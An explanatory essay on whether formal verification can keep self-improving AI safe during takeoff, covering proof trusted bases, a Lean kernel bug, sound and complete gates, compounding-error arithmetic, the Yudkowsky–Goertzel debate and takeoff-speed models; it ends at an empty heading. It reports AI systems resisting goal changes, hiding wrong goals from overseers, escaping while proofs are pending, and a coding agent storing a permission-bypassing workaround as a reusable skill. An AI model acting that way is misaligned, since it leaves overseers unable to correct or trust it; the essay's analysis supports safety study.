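# Can formal verification guarantee the safety of self-improving AI during takeoff?

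## What formal verification can promise about a machine that rewrites itself

Formal verification means giving a computer-checkable proof that a system meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) reports that by 2000 engineers routinely used automatic provers to check chip designs and critical software. Some researchers now want to apply the method to a far less settled case, AI systems that help build their successors. Whether that can work depends a good deal on what the proof has to cover.

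Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system helps build better AI, which in turn helps build the next. The classic statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes that condition, but many others omit it, including *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which ends its quotation just before it. The dispute about verification is largely about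 how to meet Good's condition.

Good's machine improves itself without human help, but today people still do some of the work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The group soon had to discuss whether the term applies when people still carry out some of the steps, or when they only supply hardware and approve proposals. Conitzer thinks a broad definition is more useful because AI already speeds up a process in which people do some of the steps, and the word "full" can mark the case in which no human takes part. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but judge that the productivity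 gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by duration. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, which leaves weeks unclassified. Chan and colleagues worry about years of advances compressed into months or less, so it makes sense to call a takeoff fast if it takes anything from days to months. Duration matters for verification because proofs take time to find and people need time to think about what they want proved. How fast takeoff could be is a separate question, with its own models and measurements.

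Each round of self-improvement produces a successor, which is either the modified system or a new one that the AI builds to replace itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divides a system's lasting state into the computing substrate, the artifacts around the model (memory, skills, tools, workflows) and the model's parameters. Any of these can change between rounds, as can the procedures that propose and judge updates. In the paper's example, two coding agents both find a workaround that bypasses a permission. One produces the unsafe answer and retains nothing. The other stores the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high task score and uses it again, and a model later trained on those workflows may inherit the shortcut. A proof about the original agent may have no bearing on that model. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence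 (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) separates the problem of verifying a fixed system once from the problem of keeping the guarantee while the system modifies itself.

### The parts of a verification

One formally verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. Its developers have proved that the kernel's machine code does what an abstract description of the kernel requires, and nothing more. That description is a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Another specification, which the developers call integrity, requires that data not change without permission. A specification can be exact and still be the wrong one, and the developers warn that formal proofs prove "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

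The proof is about a mathematical model of the system, because logic can't be applied directly to physical hardware. The model describes how the system behaves, such as which instruction changes which part of memory. If the specification concerns effects outside the computer, the model must also describe the computer's environment. This formal description of the environment is called a world model, and a proof about outside effects holds within it.

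A formal proof is a finite list of statements. Each is an axiom or an assumption, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A separate program, called the checker, tests every step.

Finding a formal proof is hard. In a language of 50 symbols there are 50<sup>100</sup> strings of length one hundred, or about 10<sup>170</sup>, and most interesting proofs are much longer than that. Mathematicians and machine-learning systems don't search blindly, but the space they search still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. After a month without success, they may be a day away from a proof, or there may be no proof to find. Checking a proof is much easier, because the checker only has to compare each line with the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath proof system that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. This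 difference makes the method attractive for AI, because an untrusted system, however clever, can do the searching while a small, simple program decides whether it succeeded.

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes: the checker, the hardware, the specification and the world model. *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions for the seL4 kernel. The proof does not cover about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of boot code. The hardware has to work as the formal model predicts, and devices that write straight to memory have to be absent or well behaved. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which the developers know is incomplete, since an observer may learn something from how long an operation takes. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory voids all the guarantees. The developers regard the list as a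 strength because a reviewer can examine a few short items instead of many thousands of lines of code. Researchers working on self-improving AI could sensibly make a similar list. The seL4 developers advise anyone who worries about the proof to focus on the assumptions, which are much more likely to cause trouble than the checker.

Checkers do fail, though. Designers try to keep them small enough for a person to inspect, and *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the goal as concentrating trust, since the need for it can't be eliminated. Lean, a widely used proof system, follows this design. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. A malicious program could exploit the bug to get any statement accepted, including false ones. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, had used it to make Lean accept a bogus proof about the Collatz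 conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a week-old version of the main independent checker also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

This was a stunt to launch a company, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that anyone who reviewed the proof could find the cheat. The same post predicts that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI review. There are defences. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) proved parts of a Lean checker correct, and found and fixed a soundness bug in the process. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", the Lean manual advises writing the theorem statement in a trusted environment and replaying the submitted proof out of reach of any code that came with it.

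### A balance that can never go negative

Suppose an agent has 100 units of money, and a few lines of code check its payments before they reach the bank. The code allows a payment of *x* only if *x* is at most the agent's balance. The specification is that the balance never falls below zero.

Let *b*<sub>n</sub> be the balance after *n* requests. The starting balance, *b*<sub>0</sub> = 100, is not negative. Suppose *b*<sub>n</sub> is not negative and the agent asks to pay *x*. If the code rejects the request, the balance doesn't change. If the code approves it, then *x* ≤ *b*<sub>n</sub>, so the new balance *b*<sub>n+1</sub> = *b*<sub>n</sub> − *x* is at least zero. By induction, the balance is never negative, however many requests the agent makes.

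The proof requires no assumptions about the agent, so its conclusion holds whether the agent is stupid, brilliant or hostile. This is what one would want from a safeguard on a machine more capable than its supervisors.

Now let the ledger lag by one payment. The agent asks to pay 60, the ledger reads 100, and the payment goes through. The true balance is 40, but the ledger still reads 100. The agent asks to pay 60 again, the code compares 60 with 100, and this payment goes through as well. The balance is minus 20. (It can get worse. The ledger now catches up with the first payment and reads 40, so a further payment of 40 passes and takes the balance to minus 60.)

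The induction is correct and the theorem is still true, but the theorem assumes that the ledger shows the current balance, and it didn't. Adding the lag to the model fixes this but gives a weaker theorem. A payment now passes only if it is no larger than the balance before the previous payment, so the overdraft can never exceed the size of that previous payment. This is also a guarantee, provided the ledger never falls more than one payment behind. Formal verification can guarantee only that the specification holds if the assumptions hold, and rechecking the proof doesn't test the assumptions.

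For a machine that rewrites itself, an even more important assumption in the example is that the spending code stays in place and all payments go through it. An agent that can edit the code or open a second account can get around the guarantee even though the theorem is still true.

### Four things a proof might cover

"Provably safe" can refer to a proof about any of four objects, and the ledger helps to keep them apart.

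Program code is the easiest thing to verify because each line has a precise meaning. This is true of the spending check, which is a few lines long, and of seL4, which is larger.

Learned weights are the numbers that training sets inside a neural network. A proof about the weights might show that the network never requests a payment above the account balance, whatever text it has read. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify easily. They expect powerful systems with proofs to be mostly ordinary code, which neural networks may help discover or write.

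Once the agent may replace the spending code with something better, it has to rely on its successor's conclusions about which further changes are safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits how far the agent can prove that this reliance is justified.

People ultimately care about effects on the world, such as whether the supplier got the money or whether the purchase hurt someone. A proof about these effects needs a model of the world, and that model can be wrong. The lagging ledger was a very small error in a very simple setting, and a model that covers more of the world could have larger ones.

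A proof about one of the four objects doesn't apply to the others. For example, a verified spending check keeps the balance from going below zero whatever weights the agent uses, but the agent can still spend all 100 units on something terrible.

### Sound gates and complete gates

A self-improving system also needs a gate, the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) quotes a technical paper to the effect that every improvement loop rests on the claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment. In a gated system, the gate supplies that signal.

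A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad change, and complete if it never rejects a good one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) defines both terms formally. Let *J*(*p*) be the true quality of a program *p*, whether or not anyone can compute it, and let *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 mean that the gate approves replacing *p* with *q*. The gate is sound if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*) whenever *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, and complete if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 whenever *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). Under this definition, any change that fails to improve the program is bad. A gate designed only for safety can be more lenient and approve any change that leaves the program meeting its specification.

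Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that refuses everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The spending check is a gate for payments. With an up-to-date ledger, it has both properties because it passes exactly the payments that leave the balance at zero or above. If it must hold 50 units in reserve, it is still sound but blocks some harmless payments. With the lagging ledger, it is still complete but no longer sound.

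Arbitrary programs are harder to judge than payments. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate which always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete for programs in general. They recover a guarantee for a search through a finite list of proposals with bounded tests, but it applies only to the score on those tests. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) gives a statistical version, replacing these two yes-or-no properties with the rates at which a gate accepts harmful and beneficial changes.

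Requiring a proof of safety for every change trades completeness for soundness. As long as the trusted base is correct, no change that violates the specification will be accepted, but good changes will also be rejected until their proofs are found. There may be many such changes, since finding proofs is the hard part.

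## The argument that only a provably safe system should be allowed to take off

Anyone who wants a gate that demands proofs has to explain why the delay is worth it. The explanation goes roughly as follows:

1. The first system to take off may gain a decisive lead over everyone else.
2. Once it is far ahead, people can no longer correct its goals.
3. It will modify itself many times, and small chances of error add up.
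4. Tests won't find all the errors in advance, because a stronger system meets situations that nobody could set up for a weaker one.
5. So someone has to prove the system safe beforehand, and only a system with such a proof should take off.

Neither of the two main texts behind this argument contains all five of its steps. Most of the material comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The word "only" comes from Tegmark and Omohundro, who call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial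 general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability).

### Where the premises come from

Yudkowsky calls the decisive lead a first-mover effect. It exists if the future depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. His example is humans, who got slightly ahead of the chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology. An AI would have to pull away before its rivals caught up, and he thinks a sudden jump is quite likely.

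Yudkowsky compares such a jump to the start of the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added uranium and graphite slowly and steadily. Once each fission caused 1.0006 further fissions on average, the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, arrive about ten seconds late. Without them, a reaction at 1.0006 would have doubled every tenth of a second. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI research, so the analogy shows only that steady inputs can have abrupt results. How fast AI improves has to be measured. Yudkowsky also plans for a jump because he considers it the conservative assumption.

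He divides the AI's life into two stages. During development, the programmers are smarter than the AI and can change its code without its consent. Later they are not, and if its goals then have unforeseen effects, it may resist correction and "probably win". Omohundro had already argued that a system with almost any goal has an incentive to apply more intelligence to that goal and to keep anyone from changing it. For example, an agent whose goal is to buy supplies cheaply will buy fewer cheap supplies if someone gives it a different goal. By its present goal that is a loss, so it has reason to resist the change even without malice.

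The same tendency would protect good goals. Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die, and an AI with the right goals would have a similar reason to keep them. But it could still make a mistake while editing itself, so his proposal requires repeated cycles of self-improvement that "precisely preserve a stable optimization target". He rules out evolutionary programming, which produces programs by variation and selection, because the resulting code does what its users asked only most of the time, under the circumstances they tested, and may also do other things.

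His doubts about testing start from a story that he admits may be apocryphal. Researchers had 100 photos of camouflaged tanks and 100 of empty forest. They trained a neural network on half of each, and it classified the other half perfectly. The army then found that it did no better than chance on new photos. The tank photos had all been taken on cloudy days and the forest photos on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing on the held-back photos didn't reveal the problem because they had the same difference in weather.

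Yudkowsky applies this to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then value it. A weak AI can produce smiles only by doing things that people like, so it passes every test. A far stronger one might satisfy the same recogniser by filling the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that the tank analogy doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, and that in his model people's expressions of agreement keep reinforcing the recognition of happiness. That reply is fair as long as the machine still depends on what people tell it, but less convincing if the machine can get their agreement by other means.

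Yudkowsky's chapter introduces formal proof with the example of computer chips. It makes sense to prove a chip's design correct when the chip has 155 million transistors and nobody can patch it afterwards. An engineer chooses the intermediate steps, a complex program fills in the formal proof, and a simple program checks it. A formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could combine invention and checking in the same way when it modifies its own code. He calls this "one way" its goals might stay knowably stable, without claiming it is the only way.

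### Adding up small errors

Suppose that each change has a 0.001 chance of ruining the system's goals, that the changes are independent, and that nobody repairs anything. The probability that a thousand changes all succeed is

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the probability of making a thousand changes without a failure is 0.999. For *n* changes, each with a small failure chance *p*, the probability of success is about *e*<sup>−pn</sup>. Keeping it at 0.99 requires a *p* of about one in 100,000 over a thousand changes and about one in 100 million over a million changes.

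Someone who prefers monitoring to proof has a good reply. If overseers catch 99% of the errors and reverse them before the next change, the chance of a lasting error falls to 0.00001 per change, and the probability of success over a thousand changes rises from 0.37 to 0.99 without any proof. But the probability falls back to 0.37 after 100,000 changes, a hundred times as many as it would take without the repairs.

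All these figures assume independence, which is doubtful here. The probability that every change succeeds depends on the chance that each one fails given that all earlier ones succeeded. That chance could fall over time, because a better system may be better at checking its own work, or rise, because later changes may be larger and harder to understand. If it starts at 0.001 and halves after every hundred changes, all thousand changes succeed with probability 0.82. If it doubles after every hundred changes instead, at least one change will almost certainly fail.

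Errors can also have a common cause. Suppose the checking procedure has a 0.001 chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that without the flaw every change is fine. A thousand changes then succeed with probability 0.999, the same as a single change. Proofs behave somewhat like this. If the trusted base has a 5% chance of containing a fatal mistake and everything else is right, the system has a 95% chance of success after ten changes or ten million. Proof is therefore attractive mainly because the risk doesn't grow with the number of changes, but the 5% risk remains. The calculation also assumes that the trusted base stays the same. A system that keeps entering new situations may need new world models, and each revision could introduce another mistake.

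The repair calculation assumes that overseers catch errors at the same rate throughout and that undoing a change undoes its effects. The constant rate is hard to defend during a takeoff. If overseers catch 99% of errors in the first 500 changes and none after that, the probability of success drops from 0.99 to 0.60. It may be even lower, because a system with the wrong goals can have a reason to hide them, so overseers may miss the errors that matter most. The 0.99 figure depends on people still being able to correct the system, which proponents of requiring proof deny.

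The calculations also treat each change as either harmless or ruinous, but a change might shift the AI's goals only a little. After a thousand equal shifts in the same direction, the goals would be 1,000 times as far from where they started as after one. If the directions were random, they would typically be about 32 times as far. Whether either distance would be disastrous depends on how far an AI's goals can be from human values without causing a disaster.

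### The only path

Tegmark and Omohundro begin their case for allowing only provably safe systems with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of some axioms can be proved from them. Even the largest computers have finitely many states. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must therefore be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find it.

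This is right about a complete formal description of a finite machine, but people can't use a proof that exists until they find it. A memory of 300 bits has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible states. Nobody will write out a proof that goes through them one at a time, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a shorter one. A system without a known proof may therefore still be safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a world could be safe without explicit proofs, but they object that people in it would have to rely on beliefs and evidence, both of which an adversary can manipulate. They consider passing an evaluation necessary but not sufficient. They also cite a result that any alignment process which weakens a bad behaviour without removing it is unsafe against adversarial prompts.

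The paper's title is unhedged, but in the text proof only "appears to be" the only hope for a guaranteed solution and "may be" the only guaranteed solution, and the paper's approach is "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk. The claims about a guaranteed solution are different from the claim about avoiding existential risk. If a guarantee means mathematical certainty, it is almost true by definition that only proof provides one. Showing that only proof avoids a catastrophe would require showing that everything else is likely to fail. The paper instead puts the burden on people with alternative approaches to explain how they guarantee success. An approach that offers only 99% confidence can't meet that standard, but neither can a proof that depends on a world model that is 99% likely to be right.

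Even so, the stakes could justify a very expensive attempt. The paper asks whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion; world output that year was about $105 trillion. It also proposes hardware that runs only code with a proof, but getting every developer to use such hardware is a separate problem.

### Goertzel's objection

In October 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) in reply to several people who had told him that his own project might kill everyone. He was then an advisor to the institute and had once held the title of Director of Research there. The Scary Idea is that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race.

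Goertzel had found no clear statement of the argument, so he assembled one from four claims he had often heard. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Second, human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift until it no longer respected them. Third, a "hard", or fast, takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it. Fourth, unless the system had a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff would probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

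He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but doubted the rest. He wrote that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed a great deal over history and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent person, and he expected the approach to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on how a takeoff would go if it started from a system that seemed friendly but had not been proven so.

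That last point counts against the Scary Idea as Goertzel words it, in which disaster is "highly likely". Yudkowsky recommends planning for a jump partly out of caution, so the point is a weaker objection to his version. If the loss is large enough, a risk of a few per cent is a good reason for precautions. But the drawbacks of the precautions count too, and Goertzel thinks they are serious. People die every day of diseases that AGI might help cure, and he suspects that humanity may be unable to manage its other dangerous technologies without AGI.

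He also doubts that provable safety is feasible. A proof about a physical machine depends on the known laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise. No formal proof can rule out aliens waiting to eat humanity once it becomes clever enough. "Friendliness" is too vague to turn into a precise goal. These objections concern the specification and the world model, and they apply to any proof about effects on the world.

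His remaining objection is that high intelligence on realistic hardware probably requires some fundamental unpredictability. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need an infeasible amount of computing power. Unpredictability doesn't necessarily rule out a safety proof, though. Yudkowsky points out that we can predict that a much stronger chess player will win without being able to predict the moves. Likewise, the spending check in the ledger example worked whatever the agent did. The difficulty is finding a comparable check for something more complex than a bank balance.

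If the other premises are true and proof is impossible, it follows that people shouldn't build the system at all, not that they should go ahead without a proof. Goertzel avoids this conclusion because he rejects those premises, so his case depends much more on rejecting them than on his doubts about whether proof is feasible.

He wants instead to learn from early systems, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot maids. Researchers would study their ethics as well as their abilities and build a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He concedes that nasty people might misuse the early systems or use them to rush out a dangerous one. The plan also depends on the early systems being informative about later ones, which the tank story calls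 into question. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) take the same middle position in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, arguing that a guarantee is unlikely but that people have other choices besides throttling development and plunging ahead recklessly.

The economist Robin Hanson shared Goertzel's doubts about proof, but for different reasons. Responding in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he was sceptical that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. If it could, he thought there was only a remote chance that a provably friendly design would constrain it. The two camps did agree on a good deal. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) with a list of shared beliefs, including that humans are on a risky course in general.

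### Forbidding the machine to rewrite itself

In 2010 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many of the Institute's supporters wrote, proposed a way to have proofs without a takeoff. Developers would build an AI that couldn't rewrite its own code, and prove its software friendly before switching it on. When they wanted a better one, they would ask it to design a successor, then prove that one friendly too before switching it on. They could repeat this as often as they liked.

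Several people replied that the ban would be hard to enforce. An AI with fixed source code can still improve itself through its data, its heuristics or the programs it runs, or it can build another AI. If more intelligence would help it reach its goals, it has a reason to get around the ban. Its owners may not want to keep the ban either, since a competitor without one could pull ahead. Yudkowsky's chapter had already made a stronger claim, that any solution which relies on the AI being unable to modify itself must be broken somewhere, and remains broken even if the AI never tries.

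Another objection was that each successor would be harder to understand than the last. The critic cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavior. The proposer answered that the AI designing the successor, not people, would have to find the proof. People would check it, and without a proof they would have no reason to trust the design. This answer is sound. As Yudkowsky (2006) observed in a draft of his chapter, nobody can predict whether an arbitrary system multiplies numbers correctly, yet engineers build chips that do because they choose designs they understand.

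The critic then asked why the AI would want its successor to share its goals. The critic argued that if people have very good reason to believe it does, they have already solved the problem, and if they don't, the AI may escape while they wait for the proof. The proposer had in mind a case where people know how to prove a fixed program friendly but not yet a self-modifying one. The AI could then save time by helping them find the missing method. The critic thought this had the order backwards.

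The two sides seem to have had different proofs in mind. A proof that a program never changes its own code doesn't rule out its building another system. If the proof for the first system covers everything the AI might bring about, including other AIs, the proposer can safely wait. But that proof has to cover effects on the world and be ready before the first system is switched on, so the plan doesn't avoid the hardest part. The plan does put a human check between generations, though a competitor might exploit the time this takes.

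### Which premises carry the word "only"

If one system gained a decisive lead, its developer's mistakes would affect everyone. If several systems of similar strength develop together, the others may be able to contain a bad one. Yudkowsky himself says that if no single defector can do catastrophic damage worldwide, it may be enough for most AIs to be friendly. Proof of safety would still be useful then, but a system without it would not necessarily be fatal.

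The compounding calculation gives a target failure rate but does not specify how to reach it. If a thousand changes are to all succeed with probability 0.99, any method that reduces lasting failures to one in 100,000 changes is sufficient.

The limits of testing don't by themselves show that formal proof is needed. According to Yudkowsky, civil engineers choose a bridge design they can analyse and add a safety margin, so that they can say it will carry at least 30 tons without relying on driving trucks across it. Few people would call this a machine-checked proof. Unlike a truck, a hostile AI would look for the weakest point, which is the best reason to want something stronger than ordinary engineering. But Yudkowsky's own answer is to build an AI that doesn't look for weaknesses because it has no wish to hurt anyone. He calls this protection "indispensable" and allows other precautions alongside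 it.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that people can't correct the system later. Monitoring and repair may be good enough while people can still correct it. Once they can't, everything has to be right in advance, which makes the case for proof much stronger, at least for whatever people can state formally.

This suggests a more limited rule, which is to require proofs only once overseers can no longer catch errors themselves. Suppose they catch 99% of errors in the first 900 of a thousand changes and none after that. The probability of success is 0.90. If they require proofs for the last hundred changes, it returns to 0.99, apart from any errors in the trusted base. But the overseers have to recognise when their own checks have stopped working, which gets harder the faster the system improves.

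## How fast self-improvement could run

Anyone checking each successor needs to know how soon the next one will arrive. A check that takes two months is useful if a generation lasts a year, but close to useless if it lasts a week. Estimates of the pace have differed enormously since at least 2008, when Yudkowsky and Hanson debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias.

### One machine or the whole economy

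Yudkowsky expected a single project to leap ahead. Evolution produced human brains, and human brains produced science, but science hasn't yet redesigned the brain, so brains stayed much the same while their products improved. An AI that can rewrite itself removes this limit, because it can use each gain in design skill to improve its next design. Yudkowsky thought this loop would either stall or keep accelerating. Steady growth would require each improvement to make the next one harder by almost exactly the right amount, which he thought unlikely.

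Hanson argued from economic history. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and has doubled about every 15 years under industry. He thought a further transition could cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. He expected even such fast growth to be spread over much of the economy, because most progress consists of small improvements by many people who copy, buy and steal one another's ideas. A single team would therefore find it very hard to outdo all the others combined.

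Robin Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, partly to help its own engineers build better tools. Hanson argued that if using tools to build better tools led to runaway improvement, Engelbart's group should have pulled far ahead of everyone else, but it didn't. Yudkowsky replied that this loop was too weak, because a better text editor speeds up only a small part of an engineer's work and doesn't improve the engineer's brain.

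If Hanson is right, checkers will face successors from many developers, none of them far ahead, whereas on Yudkowsky's view one successor would matter far more than the rest. The record so far looks more like Hanson's picture. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and took the lead, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025 and caught up. But people still took part in the research at both companies, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once an AI can do it alone.

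### Growth that explodes, continues or fades

Later writers, many of them economists, turned the argument into a question about returns to research. Let *A* be an AI system's ability at AI research, and suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*<sup>*r*</sup>.

The left side is the rate of improvement. The constant *c* sets the overall pace, and *r* determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains.

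If *r* is 1, ability grows exponentially and always takes the same time to double. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation gives infinite ability at a finite date. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then. If *r* is below 1, ability never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Suppose that ability starts at 1, that *c* is 1 and that time is in years. All three cases then begin at the same speed:

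| | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| *r* = 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| *r* = 1.5 | 4 | 400 | no value (infinite at year 2) |

After one year the numbers are still fairly close, so noisy measurements could make it hard to tell which curve a real system is on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes curves between the last two rows, where growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. One example is d*A*/d*t* = *cA* ln *A*, where the logarithm of ability grows exponentially.

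Two opposing effects determine *r*. Better AI supplies more research effort, but ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Economists often write this as

d*A*/d*t* = *cL*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>,

where *L* is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and *L* grows in proportion to *A*, then *r* = 1 + λ − β, so growth explodes only if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.8, a β of 0.3 gives *r* = 1.5 and an explosion, while a β of 1.2 gives *r* = 0.6 and fading growth.

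Ideas seem to get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites Bloom and colleagues, who found rising research effort and declining research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. But the paper adds that progress can still accelerate in calendar time if enough contributors work in parallel and share what they learn. Steady growth is also less of a coincidence than Yudkowsky thought, because even with *r* below 1, ability can grow exponentially as long as people keep adding chips and researchers at a steady percentage rate.

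### Six hundred days

Suppose that the first generation takes 180 days and that each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The second then takes 126 days, the third 88, and the tenth 180 × 0.7<sup>9</sup>, or about 7. All the generations together take

180 + 126 + 88.2 + … = 180 / (1 − 0.7) = 600 days.

The first two generations take about half of the 600 days. The first ten take 583 days, which leaves 17 days for all later generations, however many there are. If each generation doubles ability, the growth equation gives this pattern when *r* is about 1.5, because each doubling takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the last.

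If checking a generation takes 60 days, the checkers keep up for the first four generations, which take 456 days in total, and fall behind during the fifth, which takes only 43 days. The ninth generation is finished on day 576, so a check that starts then will still be running on day 600, when the series ends.

Whether this counts as a fast takeoff depends on when the system reaches human ability. If it does so at the end of the third generation, the remaining generations take 206 days, or about seven months. The total time is very sensitive to the ratio. At a ratio of 0.9, the total is 1,800 days and the tenth generation takes 70 days. At a ratio of 1 or above, the total is infinite.

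The series assumes that generations can become arbitrarily short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth toward infinity at a finite date requires it to approach zero rapidly. Suppose that nobody can train and test a new model in less than 30 days. The seventh generation then takes 30 days instead of 21, as does every later one. Ability still doubles every month, which is extremely fast, but it no longer heads for infinity on day 600. (A waiting period imposed on developers would set a floor in the same way.)

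### Computing power and experiments

One reason to expect such a floor is that AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. A million copies of an AI researcher that share one data centre may spend much of their time waiting for results. Economists have a formula for how well one input can replace another. With research labour *L* and computing power *C* given equal weight, research output is

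*R* = (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*C*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. Suppose both start at 1, and computing power stays fixed while the number of researchers grows without limit. Output then approaches a ceiling of 32 if ρ is −0.2, but only 2 if ρ is −1. Both values describe a bottleneck, but a ρ of −0.2 still leaves room for a very large speed-up.

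Evidence about ρ in AI research is limited. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily labour replaces computing power at four leading AI developers. Labour replaced computing power easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

Tom Davidson replied to the bottleneck argument the same year in work published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argued that estimates from ordinary industries are a poor guide to a huge workforce of very capable AI researchers. They could choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop failing ones early. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. These are good reasons to doubt a ceiling of 2, but they don't establish what the ceiling is.

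Another possible bottleneck is that some work has to happen in order. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. According to its title, parallelization constraints "could delay a technological singularity" even after AI has automated research. More copies of a researcher don't help when each step needs the result of the one before. If a tenth of the original 180 days goes into steps that nobody can speed up, no generation can take less than 18 days.

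*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* goes further and calls the bottlenecks "structural, not incidental". It adds that companies have strong incentives to get their models adopted across the economy, and that adoption brings its own frictions. The second point is less convincing for takeoff because a company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it.

An AI might also have its own reasons not to improve itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI, like people, has no reliable way to ensure that a more capable successor shares its goals. This could slow self-improvement if the AI has lasting goals and a say in whether to build the successor. It won't if the company makes that decision or the AI finds a way to pass on its goals.

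### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

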